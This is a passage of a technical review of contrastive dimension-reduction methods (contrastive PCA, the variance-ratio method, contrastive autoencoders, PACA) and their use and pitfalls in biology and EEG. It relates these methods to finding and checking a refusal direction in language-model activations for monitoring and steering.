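Carilli and colleagues cite earlier findings of strong sex differences in the proximal tubule, where male hormones seem to control *Acsm2*. The evidence for *Erbb4*, the top gene in the second direction, is weaker because some of it concerns a related gene. Carilli and colleagues also chose the 2,000 genes that varied most among the female nuclei, which could favour female-specific patterns. They had only four females, so one unusual animal could raise the variance of the whole group.

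### Hippocampal replay

The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, contains neurons whose firing reflects where an animal is. After a rat has run along a track, these neurons sometimes repeat their firing patterns from the run, which neuroscientists call replay. Researchers usually detect replay by recording the patterns during the run as a template, then testing whether matching patterns are more common after the run than before it.

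De Oliveira and colleagues tried to find replay without a template. They used published recordings from rats that ran along a straight track for water. At one place on the track, the rats received an unpleasant puff of air, but only when running in one direction. Earlier researchers had found replay in these recordings using templates, so the new results could be checked against theirs.

The target was activity after the task and the background was activity before it. De Oliveira and colleagues divided the recordings into 10-millisecond bins, smoothed and standardised them, and ran version 4 of their method. They used the recordings made during the task only to exclude neurons that hardly fired in them.

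To interpret the first two directions, the researchers projected the activity from the runs onto them. The start of the track, the location of the air puff and the end of the track occupied mostly separate regions of the plot, with bundles of paths running between them. PCA on the task activity gave a very similar plot. The method had therefore recovered the structure of the task from recordings made before and after the task.

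The track appeared only when de Oliveira and colleagues contrasted the earlier and later recordings. PCA on each set alone gave plots that resembled each other but not the task. This check matters because neurons that respond to location might show some spatial structure along many directions, even without the contrast.

Contrastive PCA, with α set to about 1.4 and two components requested, revealed this same track in these recordings. De Oliveira and colleagues could recognise it only because they had the runs to compare it with.

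The study gives good evidence that a background can reveal a pattern nobody specified in advance. It also shows that the pattern can be continuous, such as position along a track, rather than a set of clusters. Its main weakness is that de Oliveira and colleagues judged the similarity of the plots by eye. They did not measure how much of the additional variance came from replay and how much from other changes between the two periods, such as how alert the rat was.

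### Common spatial patterns

The ratio has been used for much longer in electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. There the method is called common spatial patterns, and Carilli and colleagues trace it to a 1990 paper by Koles, Lazar and Zhou. According to *Improving the Performance of an EEG-Based Motor Imagery Brain Computer Interface*, EEG researchers first used it to detect abnormal recordings. They later adopted it for brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device through brain signals.

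A typical interface asks the user to imagine moving the left or the right hand. Imagining a movement weakens certain rhythms over the part of the brain that controls that hand. The best place to detect this differs between people, because their brains fold differently and the signals spread as they travel to the scalp. A fixed pair of electrodes is therefore not ideal, and common spatial patterns learns a weighted combination of all the electrodes for each user:

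1. Filter the signals so that only the frequencies of the relevant rhythm remain. The variance of a filtered signal is its power, so a high variance means a strong rhythm.
2. Compute the covariance between electrodes during left-hand trials, Σ₁, and during right-hand trials, Σ₂.
3. Solve Σ₁w = λΣ₂w. Each solution w is a set of electrode weights, called a spatial filter, and λ is the ratio of its variance in left-hand trials to its variance in right-hand trials.
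4. Keep a few filters with the largest λ and a few with the smallest.
5. Compute the variance of each new trial through these filters, and pass the results to a simple classifier.

This is the generalised eigenvalue problem from the ratio method, with right-hand trials as the background. *Towards Zero Training for Brain-Computer Interfacing* uses an equivalent form that gives each filter a relative variance d = λ/(1 + λ), which lies between 0 and 1. A filter with three times as much variance in left-hand trials as in right-hand trials has λ = 3 and d = 0.75.

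A difference of means would be almost useless here, because the filtered signal swings above and below zero and averages close to zero in both kinds of trial. The two kinds differ in the size of the swings.

Neither kind of trial is a pure background, since each contains a rhythm that the other lacks. The comparison still removes nuisance variation, such as eye blinks and unrelated rhythms, when it is equally strong in both, because its λ is near 1 and the method keeps only the extremes. Unlike the studies of mice and cells, this one needs a label for every training trial, but it allows a much stricter check of whether the classifier correctly predicts trials it was not trained on.

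*The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (Chevallier, Carrara and colleagues, 2024) counts common spatial patterns among the methods that brought the first breakthrough in classifying EEG signals. These methods greatly improved accuracy with simple classifiers and ranked at the top of the field's competitions.

Newer methods now outperform them. Chevallier and colleagues compared 30 procedures on 36 public datasets, 14 of which involved imagined movement. Riemannian methods, which compare whole covariance matrices using the geometry of the space these matrices form, performed best. This suggests that covariance was the right thing to look at, but that a few directions miss some of the useful information in it.

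For these scores, Chevallier and colleagues shuffled the trials within a single session, then divided them into training and test sets. They describe such scores as an upper bound on what a user would get from a working interface. Electrodes move slightly between sessions and people become tired, so a filter that works well in one session may do worse in the next.

EEG researchers also use the ratio to find variation they want to discard. Woller and colleagues cite its use to remove artefacts from electrical brain stimulation, and *Suppressing Non-Stationary Motion Artefacts in Mobile EEG Using Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition* applies it to artefacts caused by the wearer's movement.

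### What the successful comparisons had in common

In most of these studies, the background shared the main nuisance variation with the target. Abid and colleagues recommend choosing backgrounds on this principle, such as healthy people for patients, measurements before a treatment for those after it, and a uniform group for a mixed one. The replay study is close to the second of these and the mouse study to the third.

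The background does not have to match the target data exactly. Jackson and colleagues used a version of ρPCA that accounts for location to study a slice of a colorectal tumour. Their background was single cells from nearby healthy tissue in the same patient, with no record of each cell's location. The first direction distinguished tumour from non-tumour areas, even when they replaced the background with an unmatched sample.

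The background can also contain some of the signal. In another study, Abid and colleagues analysed genetic variants from people in five Mexican states. PCA mostly arranged them by their proportions of European and Native American ancestry. With a background of people from Mexico and Europe, contrastive PCA placed people from the same state closer together. The two groups furthest apart in the plot, Sonorans and Mayans from Yucatán, also live furthest apart. Because the background included Mexicans, it probably contained some regional variation, but the variation between European and Native American ancestry was far larger. This suggests that a few refusals among the background prompts might do little harm when looking for a refusal direction, as long as the nuisance variation in those prompts is much greater than the variation due to refusal.

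The target dataset must itself vary in the property of interest. The mouse and leukaemia datasets each contained a mix of known groups, and the recordings made after the rats' task presumably included moments with and without replay. If the mouse target had contained only mice with Down syndrome, there would not have been two groups to find.

The most convincing studies could also check their results against independent evidence. Abid and colleagues warn that contrastive PCA provides no p-values, so its patterns need confirmation from further tests or knowledge of the subject. A mouse's genotype, the layout of a track and the hand a person was asked to imagine moving can all provide such confirmation. Jackson and colleagues contrasted gene activity in 23 people after the second dose of a COVID-19 vaccine with activity after the first. In genes that respond to viruses, the additional variation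 came early, which fits the published finding that this response peaked a day sooner after the second dose. The two clusters of diabetic cells still lack a comparable check, and finding out whether they are forms of the disease would require clinical records or a new group of patients.

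## What do latent-variable and deep contrastive models add?

Contrastive PCA and the ratio method work directly on two covariance matrices. Latent-variable models instead describe how the data might have arisen. They assume that each data point depends on a few unobserved (latent) factors, some of which vary in both datasets and some only in the target. Researchers estimate these factors from the data. This approach can handle missing values, outliers and count data, and it extends to factors with nonlinear effects.

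### The linear model

Severson, Ghosh and Ng (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning with Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, describe a target point x and a background point y as

x = Sz + Wt + μₓ + ε

y = Sz + μᵧ + ε

Here z holds the shared factors and t the target-only factors. Each column of S or W is the direction in which one factor moves the data. The datasets' averages are μₓ and μᵧ, and ε is noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. For refusal, z might include topic and length, and t might be the tendency to refuse. Because each dataset has its own average, the model ignores any difference between the averages, as contrastive PCA does.

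The factors are independent and have variance 1, so their contributions to the covariance simply add up:

covariance of x = SSᵀ + WWᵀ + σ²I

covariance of y = SSᵀ + σ²I

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves WWᵀ, the target-only part. If there is one target-only factor, W is a single column w, and WWᵀ determines w up to sign. If there are several, WWᵀ determines the space spanned by the columns of W but not the individual columns, because replacing W with WR, for any orthogonal matrix R, leaves WWᵀ unchanged.

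With exact covariances, this is contrastive PCA at α = 1, but the estimation differs. Severson and colleagues use alternating updates to find the S, W and σ² that make both datasets most probable. When the shared and target-only directions are at right angles, each update of W first removes most of the target variation that the shared factors explain, and each update of S does the reverse. They compare this to contrastive PCA with a very large α.

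*Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* disputes that the latent-variable model is clearly linked to contrastive PCA, but the model is linked to the ratio method. If we know the background covariance B and rescale the space as the ratio method does, the model's most probable single factor corresponds to that method's direction v. In the original space, the factor moves the data along w, which is proportional to Bv. These directions generally differ, so we should use v to read the factor and w to describe its effect.

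The model might therefore favor near-constant directions, as the ratio method does, depending on the number of shared factors. In the three-axis example, if both datasets have the same number of points, a model with one shared and one target-only factor fits best when the shared factor is topic and the target-only factor is the concept. It estimates the noise variance at about 0.35, far more than the variance on the near-constant axis. With two shared factors, the second covers the concept axis, the noise estimate falls to 0.01, and the target-only factor moves to the near-constant axis. Too many shared factors can thus cause the same error as too large an α.

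The clearest gains are practical, such as handling missing data. In the mouse protein data, about 1.6% of the values are missing, and Severson and colleagues deleted more until 25%, 50% or 75% were gone. A version of their model that tolerates outliers separated the two kinds of mice better than contrastive PCA, which needed the missing values filled in with averages. Activations have no missing entries, so this advantage does not apply to language models.

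Another version uses a penalty to set the weights of unhelpful measurements to zero. Severson and colleagues tried it on 23 body-sensor readings, with cycling and squatting as the target and lying still as the background. It separated the two activities without using any of the six magnetometer readings. However, they chose the strength of the penalty by inspecting the results, which has the same drawback as choosing α by eye.

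### A probabilistic contrastive PCA and a model for counts

*Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* uses only one set of factors. It models both datasets as Wz + ε and chooses W and σ² to maximise

p(target | W, σ²) / p^γ

The best W fits the target data well and the background data poorly. On complete data with n target points and m background points, the method finds the same directions as contrastive PCA with α = γm/n. It can also handle missing data and attach uncertainty to its estimates.

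Probabilistic contrastive PCA has a solution only if γ is below n/m, and the paper presents this narrower range as making γ easier to tune. The limit is equivalent to α < 1, but the three-axis example and the simulations by de Oliveira and colleagues all needed a larger α, so the method could not have found the right direction in any of them.

Gene activity is measured in counts, which do not fit a normal distribution well. Hawke and colleagues describe a contrastive Poisson latent variable model for such data. It keeps the shared and target-only factors but uses them to predict each gene's average count. It also adjusts for how many molecules the sequencer read in each cell, and gives each gene a multiplier to account for an overall shift in activity between conditions. Without the multiplier, a gene that was simply more active in the target might also look more variable, because the variance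 of a Poisson count equals its average. Activations are not counts, so they do not need this model.

### Replacing the equations with a neural network

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses each data point into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder uses the code to reconstruct the data point. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that stray far from a standard normal distribution.

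Abid and Zou (2019), in *Contrastive Variational Autoencoder Enhances Salient Features*, use two encoders and one decoder. One encoder produces a shared code z and the other a target-only code t. The decoder f then rebuilds the data as

target: x ≈ f(z, t)

background: y ≈ f(z, 0)

Since the decoder receives only z for background data, z has to encode everything in the background. The code t can encode anything else in the target. Severson and colleagues had earlier proposed a more restricted version, in which the decoder adds a shared part and a target-only part. Abid and Zou let the two codes interact, so the same factor can affect different data points differently.

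They tested this on the leukaemia patient's cells from before and after the transplant. The silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.012 for an ordinary variational autoencoder and 0.227 for the contrastive one. The contrastive model separated the groups better, but they still overlapped considerably. The ordinary autoencoder never saw the healthy background cells, so the comparison shows that using a background helps, but not whether a nonlinear model does. A comparison with contrastive PCA would have been more informative about the nonlinear model.

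Weinberger, Lin and Lee adapted the design to single-cell data in contrastiveVI, which appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2023 (Allen School, *Distinctions with a difference*, 2023). It uses the same two codes and shared decoder, with a probability distribution suited to gene counts (scvi-tools, *contrastiveVI*). *Modeling variable guide efficiency in pooled CRISPR screens with ContrastiveVI+* (2024) presents a later version for gene-editing experiments in which some cells receive the editing tool but show no effect. This version infers which target cells the edit changed. Prompts meant to provoke some behaviour could pose a similar problem, because the model will not show the behaviour every time.

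An independent comparison in *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (Lopez, Huetter and colleagues, 2024) was less favourable to contrastiveVI. It used 33,820 cancer cells in which researchers had altered one or two of 105 genes. It clustered the cells by their target-only codes and measured how well the clusters agreed with the known effects of the alterations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. ContrastiveVI scored 0.30 and an ordinary variational autoencoder with its code split in two afterwards scored 0.28, a difference that means little given standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06 over five runs. ContrastiveVI did keep the two codes more separate, with a correlation of 0.34 when predicting one from the other, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary autoencoder.

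### Brain anatomy in autism

The best-known application outside genomics is *Contrastive machine learning reveals the structure of neuroanatomical variation within autism* (Aglinskas, Hartshorne and Anzellotti, 2022). Brain scans vary for many reasons unrelated to autism, including differences between scanners. The researchers trained a contrastive variational autoencoder on scans of 512 autistic people as the target and 470 other people as the background, then tested whether people with similar codes also had similar symptoms.

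The autism-specific code correlated with differences in symptoms, and the shared code correlated better with age and scanner type. According to a summary of the work, *Precision psychiatry requires disentangling disorder‐specific variation*, an ordinary variational autoencoder showed little or no relationship between anatomy and symptoms. The training did not use the symptom scores, so they provide an independent check that the clusters of diabetic cells lacked.

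Aglinskas and colleagues also found that autistic people's brain anatomy varies along continuous dimensions rather than falling into distinct subtypes. This conclusion is somewhat less secure than the link to symptoms, because training pulls the codes towards a single normal distribution, which could blur weak clusters. The digits in Abid and Zou's images of digits on grass still formed clusters despite this pull.

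The usual alternative to a contrastive model is to match each autistic participant with a similar control. *Disentangling disorder-specific variation is key for precision psychiatry in autism* argues that matching works only if the shared sources of variation are few and known. Balancing two sets of prompts by hand has the same limitation, whereas a background dataset can also help with shared sources that nobody has identified.

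### Leakage between the codes

Setting t to zero for the background does not guarantee that the two codes hold the right information. Weinberger, Beebe-Wang and Lee (2022), in *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, identified two problems. The shared code can be distributed differently in the target and the background, which lets it carry target-only information. The target-only encoder can output anything for background data, because training replaces that output with zero before it reaches the decoder.

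They measured the consequences on photographs of celebrities wearing either glasses or caps, with photographs of celebrities without glasses or headwear as the background. They used a simple classifier to distinguish glasses from caps based on one code at a time. With Abid and Zou's method, the classifier was right 75% of the time using the target-only code and 81% using the shared code, so the information was easier to read from the shared code, where it didn't belong. The same happened with gut cells from mice that had one of two infections, with accuracies of 83% and 90%.

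Weinberger and colleagues added two penalties. One makes the distribution of shared codes similar in both datasets, and the other pushes the target-only codes of background data towards zero. For the gut cells, accuracy using the target-only code rose to 95%, while accuracy using the shared code fell to 78%. This was a clear improvement, but the shared code still contained a good deal of target-only information. The current version of contrastiveVI also includes a penalty against leakage, but its strength is zero by default, according to scvi-tools' *scvi.external.ContrastiveVI*.

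The first penalty could do harm if the background is a poor match for the target. For example, if weapons come up more often in the target prompts than in the background prompts, the shared code should reflect that. The penalty discourages this, so some of the topic difference may end up in the target-only code.

### When the data can settle the answer

Leakage might be a fault of training, or the data might be unable to determine the right codes. A model is identifiable if only one solution fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling. Lopez and colleagues show that contrastive autoencoders are not identifiable in general. Their counterexample has two shared factors, z₁ and z₂, and one target-only factor, t. It rotates the point (z₁, z₂) around the origin by an angle equal to t. The cloud of points is circular, so it looks the same after the rotation, and in the background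 data t is zero, so nothing moves. A decoder that undoes the rotation therefore fits both datasets exactly as well as the original decoder, and more data would not help to choose between them, even though the new "shared" code depends on t.

They also prove that the data do determine which information is shared and which is target-only if the decoder never maps two codes to the same output and is piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of linear pieces joined together. Many common neural networks are piecewise affine. The guarantee covers each code as a whole, not the individual numbers in it, and it assumes the correct number of factors.

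That last assumption matters. Lopez and colleagues simulated data with five shared and five target-only factors and scored how well each code recovered its own factors without picking up the others. The standard method scored 0.83 with five target-only dimensions, 0.66 with ten and 0.58 with fifteen. Most of the leakage was from the shared factors into the target-only code, which is more harmful than the reverse when that code is meant to isolate one concept. Penalising dependence between the codes raised the ten-dimension score to as much as 0.77, but too strong a penalty reduced it to 0.32.

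Linear models are less sensitive to the number of dimensions. Lopez and colleagues prove that extra dimensions do not mix the two kinds of factor if the data come from a linear model and the fit is exact. The three-axis example does not meet these conditions, because the target varies more on all three axes and the model has only one target-only factor. Real data may not meet them either, so the number of dimensions still matters.

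### The cost of giving up a fixed direction

Monitoring and steering with a direction both rely on v being the same for every prompt. The linear model provides such a direction, but a neural decoder generally does not. To raise the target-only factor by an amount c, one would replace the activation h with

h + f(z, t + c) − f(z, t)

In the linear model, the change is always cw. With a neural decoder, it depends on z and t, so the change that makes refusal more likely could differ between a question about weapons and one about medicine. Averaging the change over many prompts would give one direction, but would lose the flexibility that justified using a neural network. Applying the full formula would require running extra networks alongside the language model.

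Monitoring is easier, since the target-only encoder could supply the alarm score by itself. But most ordinary prompts would resemble the background data, and the original method doesn't constrain that encoder's output on background data. In the leukaemia data, a classifier could distinguish the target-only codes of healthy cells from zero with 92% accuracy. Weinberger and colleagues' penalty reduced this to 53%, so a monitor would need a similar penalty to avoid false alarms.

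Severson and colleagues also note that nonlinear models usually need many examples, and they used 30,000 images in each dataset for the digits on grass. In *Enhancing scientific discoveries in molecular biology with deep generative models*, Lopez, Gayoso and Yosef (2020) explain that a linear model is easy to interpret because it gives one coefficient per gene, while a neural network usually fits better but is a black box.

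If refusal lies along a direction, a linear model can represent it without these drawbacks. A nonlinear model's extra flexibility would be more useful for a concept like the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, but no single direction would represent that concept anyway.

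## Where did the methods mislead biologists, and what checks followed?

Contrastive PCA and the ratio method return a top direction for any pair of datasets, even two random halves of one dataset. That direction may reflect the pattern of interest, or it may reflect skin colour, a laboratory procedure or chance. Biologists and statisticians have encountered all three problems, and most of the checks they devised need only the two datasets.

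### Clear clusters with the wrong meaning

De Oliveira and colleagues tested contrastive PCA on photographs of faces, looking for differences in expression. At α = 0.2 the method picked out skin colour instead, and this wrong result looked better than the correct one at α = 1.7. The same people were in both datasets, so skin colour should have had the same variance, V, in each. The method subtracts α times the variance in one dataset from the variance in the other, so at α = 0.2 skin colour scores V − 0.2V = 0.8V and keeps most of its variance. At α = 1.7 it scores −0.7V, and the direction instead reflected furrowed eyebrows and the area around the mouth and nose.

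De Oliveira and colleagues needed labels to identify the right answer, but a simple check without labels would probably have ruled out the wrong one, skin colour. The ratio of target variance to background variance along the skin-colour direction should be close to 1, because skin colour varies about as much in the target as in the background. The check would miss a nuisance that really does vary more in the target. For example, lighting would have passed if the photographers had lit the emotional faces in the target less consistently than the neutral ones in the background.

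Choosing α automatically does not solve the problem. In *Phenotypic subtyping via contrastive learning* (2023), Gorla, Sankararaman and colleagues used the contrastive PCA software to select a single value, and it always returned α = 0, which is ordinary PCA. They also note that cross-validation, the usual way to tune a parameter, generally fails here because unwanted biological variation reappears in new data from the same population. For example, skin colour would divide a second set of photographs as cleanly as the first.

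### A background with variation of its own

A background can also distort the result by containing a pattern that the target lacks. Suppose the target has a signal with variance 4 along the horizontal axis, plus noise with variance 1 in every direction. If the background contains only the noise, both the subtraction and the ratio find the horizontal axis. If the background also has a pattern with variance 4 along a line at 45° to the signal, both methods return a direction tilted away from that pattern. The tilt from the signal is 22.5° for contrastive PCA with α = 1 and about 37° for the ratio method.

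Park, Sun and colleagues, in *Systematic Background Selection for Enhanced Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025), note that researchers had no established criterion for choosing a background. They propose a test called BasCoD, which treats a background as valid if it varies only in ways that the target also varies. Hawke and colleagues describe the linear version in their 2025 review:

1. Estimate the directions along which the target varies, and let P₀ be the projection onto the subspace they span.
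2. Estimate the directions along which the candidate background varies, and write them as the columns of a matrix Γ.
3. Project each column onto the target's subspace. If the background is valid, this changes nothing, so Γ = P₀Γ.
4. Compute the correlation between each column and its projection, and combine the results into one p-value.

A small p-value means the background has variation of its own and should be excluded. In the example above, the background's own pattern lies at 45° to the only direction in which the target varies systematically, so the correlation would be about 0.7 instead of 1. A contrastive autoencoder has no such matrix, so the test first approximates one by regressing the data on the codes.

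Park and colleagues applied BasCoD to a range of single-cell datasets and report that it led to clearer contrasts. However, passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the null hypothesis is that the background is valid. A bad background may therefore pass because the sample is small.

The test also checks only one requirement for a background. A background of only cooking questions would pass if the target also had some, but it could not remove the difference between questions about weapons and questions about medicine. A background full of refusals would also pass, because refusal is one of the ways the target varies.

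### Is there anything to find?

In *Contrastive dimension reduction: when and how?* (2024), Hawke and colleagues test whether the target's subspace lies inside the background's. If it does, the target has no direction of its own for a contrastive method to find.

They compare the subspaces using principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the target's subspace lies inside the background's, every angle is zero, so every cosine is 1.

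In practice, one takes the top eigenvectors of each covariance matrix as the columns of two matrices, U for the target and W for the background. The singular values of UᵀW are the cosines, and the test statistic is the smallest of them. Sampling error keeps it below 1 even when there is no target-only direction, so Hawke and colleagues use a bootstrap to find out how far below 1 it falls by chance:

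1. Draw a new target sample, with replacement, from the target data.
2. Draw a new background sample, with replacement, from the target and background data combined. This background contains whatever the target contains, as the null hypothesis requires.
3. Compute the smallest cosine again, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the smallest cosine was lower than in the real data. The estimated number of target-only dimensions is the number of cosines below 0.9 (angles above about 26°). If the target's subspace has more dimensions than the background's, the difference is added to this estimate.

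Hawke and colleagues tested both procedures on simulated data with 100 points in each group. When the target group had six dimensions of its own, the estimate was correct in all 100 runs and the p-value averaged 0.029. When it had none, the p-value averaged 0.81, but the estimate averaged 0.44 dimensions instead of zero. Judging by the spread, the estimation procedure reported a nonexistent dimension in roughly four runs out of ten. They suggest a stricter cutoff than 0.9 for such cases.

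The results on ten real datasets were less clear. In four of them, including the mouse proteins, the estimated target subspace had more dimensions than the background's, so the test did not apply. These are some of the other results:

| Target and background | p-value | Estimated target-only dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Digits on grass, and grass | 0.008 | 5 |
| Body sensors during exercise, and lying still | below 0.001 | 1 |
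| Leukaemia patients' cells, and healthy cells | 0.073 | 17 |
| Infected mice's gut cells, and healthy mice's | 0.161 | 10 |
| Celebrities with glasses, and without | 0.138 | 1 |

The estimate of 17 dimensions seems inconsistent with a test that finds no significant evidence of even one. Hawke and colleagues attribute the high p-values to the test being conservative and to nonlinear patterns that a linear subspace cannot capture. The celebrity result may have a simpler explanation. Everyone in the target data wore glasses, so the presence of glasses was a difference between averages, which centring removes, leaving only differences among the glasses to detect.

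Both procedures need the number of dimensions in each dataset as an input. Hawke and colleagues argue that errors in these numbers do little harm, because an error of one in either changes the final estimate by at most one. But an error of one can also determine whether the test applies. The test did not apply to the mouse proteins, where the estimates were five dimensions for the target and four for the background. It would have applied if the background estimate had been five.

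A more serious limitation for language models is that the procedures compare directions but ignore how much the data vary along them. In the three-axis example, the topic and concept axes have the most variance in both datasets. Keeping two dimensions for each dataset therefore gives identical subspaces and an estimate of zero, even though the concept varies four times as much in the target. A background dataset containing a few refusals could hide a real difference in the same way.

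The two tests together cannot identify the concept either. The cooking background would pass BasCoD, and Hawke and colleagues' test would correctly detect extra dimensions in the target, but those dimensions could represent weapons and medicine rather than the concept.

### A signal weaker than the shared variation

Gorla and colleagues wanted to find subtypes of disease, which usually have much smaller effects than ancestry, cell type or laboratory procedure. They could raise α to infinity, which would exclude every direction in which the background sample varies, including many where it varies only through noise. With 2,000 measurements per person and 1,500 people in the background, only about 500 dimensions would remain, and a signal unrelated to the noise would keep about a quarter of its variance.

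Their method, Phenotype Aware Components Analysis (PACA), removes only the directions that the two datasets share. It finds them with canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the weighted combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. Researchers usually combine measurements, but PACA combines people:

1. Find a weighted sum of the target samples and a weighted sum of the background samples that are as similar as possible. Each sum is a direction in the space of measurements, and a close match suggests a shared source of variation.
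2. Repeat this to find further shared directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones.
3. Remove the first k of these directions from the target data.
4. Run ordinary PCA on what remains.

The method tries different values of k, the number of shared directions to remove, to find the smallest that exposes the signal. For each value, it tests whether the top remaining component has more variance than chance would produce, in both the target and the background. If it does in both, the method normally removes more shared directions. If it does only in the target, the method tries removing fewer.

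The search still relies on a threshold, although Gorla and colleagues say that it avoids the need for a contrast parameter. By default, a component that is significant in both datasets counts as target-only if its variance is more than ten times as large in the target. The concept in the three-axis example has only four times as much variance in the target, so PACA would probably treat it as shared and keep removing directions.

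One test for false positives randomly divided healthy people into "cases" and "controls", so any subtype found among the cases had to be spurious. In one collection of gene-activity data, with a target error rate of 5%, PACA detected a subtype less than 5% of the time, compared with about 7% for contrastive PCA with α at infinity and about 13% for PCA. The same check would be easy to run on prompts by randomly dividing a background dataset in two.

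In simulations that contained real subtypes, PACA outperformed contrastive PCA except when the signal was very strong, even though Gorla and colleagues used the true subtypes to pick the best α for contrastive PCA. They also compared the methods using chemical marks on DNA from the blood of 481 people of Mexican or Puerto Rican descent, with 651 Europeans as the background. PACA separated the Mexican and Puerto Rican groups after removing 11 shared directions, while contrastive PCA did not separate them at any α they tried.

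PACA assumes that the signal is at right angles to the shared variation. In simulations that badly violated this assumption, no method could detect the subtypes. The assumption is doubtful for language models, whose concept directions overlap. If a refusal direction lay at 45° to a topic direction, removing the topic direction would also remove half of the variance due to refusal.

Large samples also limit the method. If the two datasets together have more data points than dimensions, some weighted sums will match perfectly even if the datasets share nothing. With 2,500 prompts in each dataset and 4,096 dimensions, this happens in about 900 directions. Gorla and colleagues offer a version for large samples that uses random subsets of the data.

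In the most instructive case, biologists pooled gene activity from 472 people with schizophrenia and 172 with bipolar disorder as the target, with 644 controls as the background, to see whether a method could recover the two diagnoses. The first component from PCA mostly captured how the laboratory had prepared the samples (r = 0.70). Its weaker correlation with diagnosis (r = −0.26) could be mistaken for success. The preparation also differed slightly between the two diagnoses (r = 0.12).

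Gorla and colleagues adjusted for the first two PCA components, which separated the preparations perfectly. PACA's top component was still associated with diagnosis (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁷), but contrastive PCA's was not, even at its best α (p = 0.056). They also showed that PACA's component corresponded to genetic differences between the patients, which is stronger support than the diagnosis alone because it comes from another kind of measurement.

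A background dataset cannot help remove nuisance variation that occurs only in the target dataset. For studies that combine data from several hospitals, Gorla and colleagues advise researchers to consider dropping any hospital that supplied only cases or only controls. Similarly, if all the harmful prompts come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, no contrastive method can separate harmfulness from differences in writing style between the collections.

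### Overfitting in EEG

Common spatial patterns, the version of the ratio method used in EEG, work poorly when there are few trials. According to *Cognitive Workload of Tugboat Captains in Realistic Scenarios*, they tend to overfit to single muscle and eye movements, and to anything else that differs statistically between the two conditions. *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems* attributes part of this to averaging covariance matrices over trials, because averages are sensitive to outliers.

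Suppose a filter's output has a variance of 1 in every right-hand trial and in 49 of 50 left-hand trials. In the other left-hand trial, the person blinks and the variance is 101. The left-hand average is then (49 + 101)/50 = 3, so the ratio of the left-hand average to the right-hand average is 3, the same as if a real rhythm were three times as strong in every left-hand trial. Without the blink trial, the ratio is 1.

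The usual remedy is to regularise the covariance matrices before computing the ratio. The form in *Application of multi-task transfer learning* is, for equal numbers of trials,

C = (1 − γ) [β C_own + (1 − β) C_others] + γcI

where C_own comes from the person who will use the interface, C_others comes from other people, and β and γ are between 0 and 1. The last term adds the same variance in every direction, like the μI in the regularised ratio. Here c is the average variance per electrode, so γ does not depend on the units of measurement.

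Regularisation helps, but the gain depends on how researchers choose its strength. *Cross-Modal Transfer Learning From EEG to Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy for Classification Task* compared three versions on EEG recordings from 29 people. Plain common spatial patterns classified 70.2% of trials correctly. With the regularisation chosen by cross-validation, accuracy rose only to 72.2%, and it fell for nine of the 29 people. An ensemble of several regularised versions reached 78.2% and was more accurate than the plain method for everyone. The ensemble's figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers set one of its parameters to the value that gave the highest average accuracy.

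Simple regularisation may be enough. *Correlation-based common spatial pattern (CCSP)* introduced a more elaborate penalty, based on how signals correlate over time, and tested it on 17 people with two classes of imagined movement. Its mean accuracy was 6.9% higher than that of plain common spatial patterns, but only 0.58% higher than that of a version with a simpler penalty, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix, so the simpler penalty achieved most of the gain. In a test with more than two classes and 12 people, the new method beat the same two methods by 2.23% and 1.49% respectively, so the simpler penalty helped much less.

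Adding the identity matrix protects against sampling error but not drift, where the true covariance changes between sessions. Data from other people may help a little, since a pattern that many people share is less likely to depend on one session. Devlaminck, Wyns and colleagues (2011), in *Multisubject Learning for Common Spatial Patterns in Motor-Imagery BCI*, learned filters from several people at once and saw a clear improvement for only some of them. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Kernel Common Spatial Patterns for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface Classification*, instead transformed the data so that other people's recordings and the new user's have similar distributions. The only direct check for drift is to test the filter on a session not used in training.

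For language models, a new set of prompts is the closest equivalent of a new session. Researchers could also use the covariance of activations from other prompts, as long as those activations come from the same model and layer, because the coordinates of one model's activation space do not correspond to those of another's.

### What remains unsolved, and what carries over to activations

In their review, Hawke and colleagues recommend choosing a background first, then testing whether the target has any signal of its own, then estimating its dimension, and only then picking a method. They also list several problems that this order does not solve.

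The first problem is tuning. Most papers that introduce a method show that it works well at some setting, but give little guidance on choosing that setting for new data. Two researchers with similar data could reach different conclusions just because they tuned the method differently.

Directions are also hard to interpret, even in genomics, where each weight belongs to a named gene. Those found in a language model's activations are likely to be harder, because a single coordinate usually has no clear meaning. Researchers would have to read the prompts that score highest and lowest along a direction, or steer the model along it and see what changes.

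Most methods compare exactly two groups. Tu and colleagues' method accepts several backgrounds, but it is unclear how to combine several targets, or how to handle a condition that varies by degree, such as the dose of a drug. Prompts that resemble a test to varying degrees would present the same difficulty.

Few of the methods estimate how uncertain their directions are. The review suggests checking whether results stay stable when the background changes slightly. This would expose a direction that depends on a few background prompts, but it would miss a nuisance like skin colour, which would remain stable.

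Someone looking for a safety-relevant direction could adapt the checks from biology as follows:

1. Draw the target and background from the same prompt collections, and drop any collection that supplies only one of them.
2. Divide the background prompts at random into a false target and a false background, then run the whole procedure on them, including the choice of α or μ. Repeating this shows how large a ratio chance can produce.
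3. Measure the ratio of target to background variance along the real direction, using prompts that played no part in finding it.
4. Correlate the scores vᵀh with length, topic, format and source, as well as with the behaviour of interest. A stronger correlation with one of the nuisances is a warning.
5. Resample whole prompts, not tokens, and measure the angle between the resulting directions. Then leave out the most extreme prompts and see whether the direction moves.
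6. Compare the scores with evidence that the method did not use, such as whether the model refused each prompt, on a collection that is new to the method.

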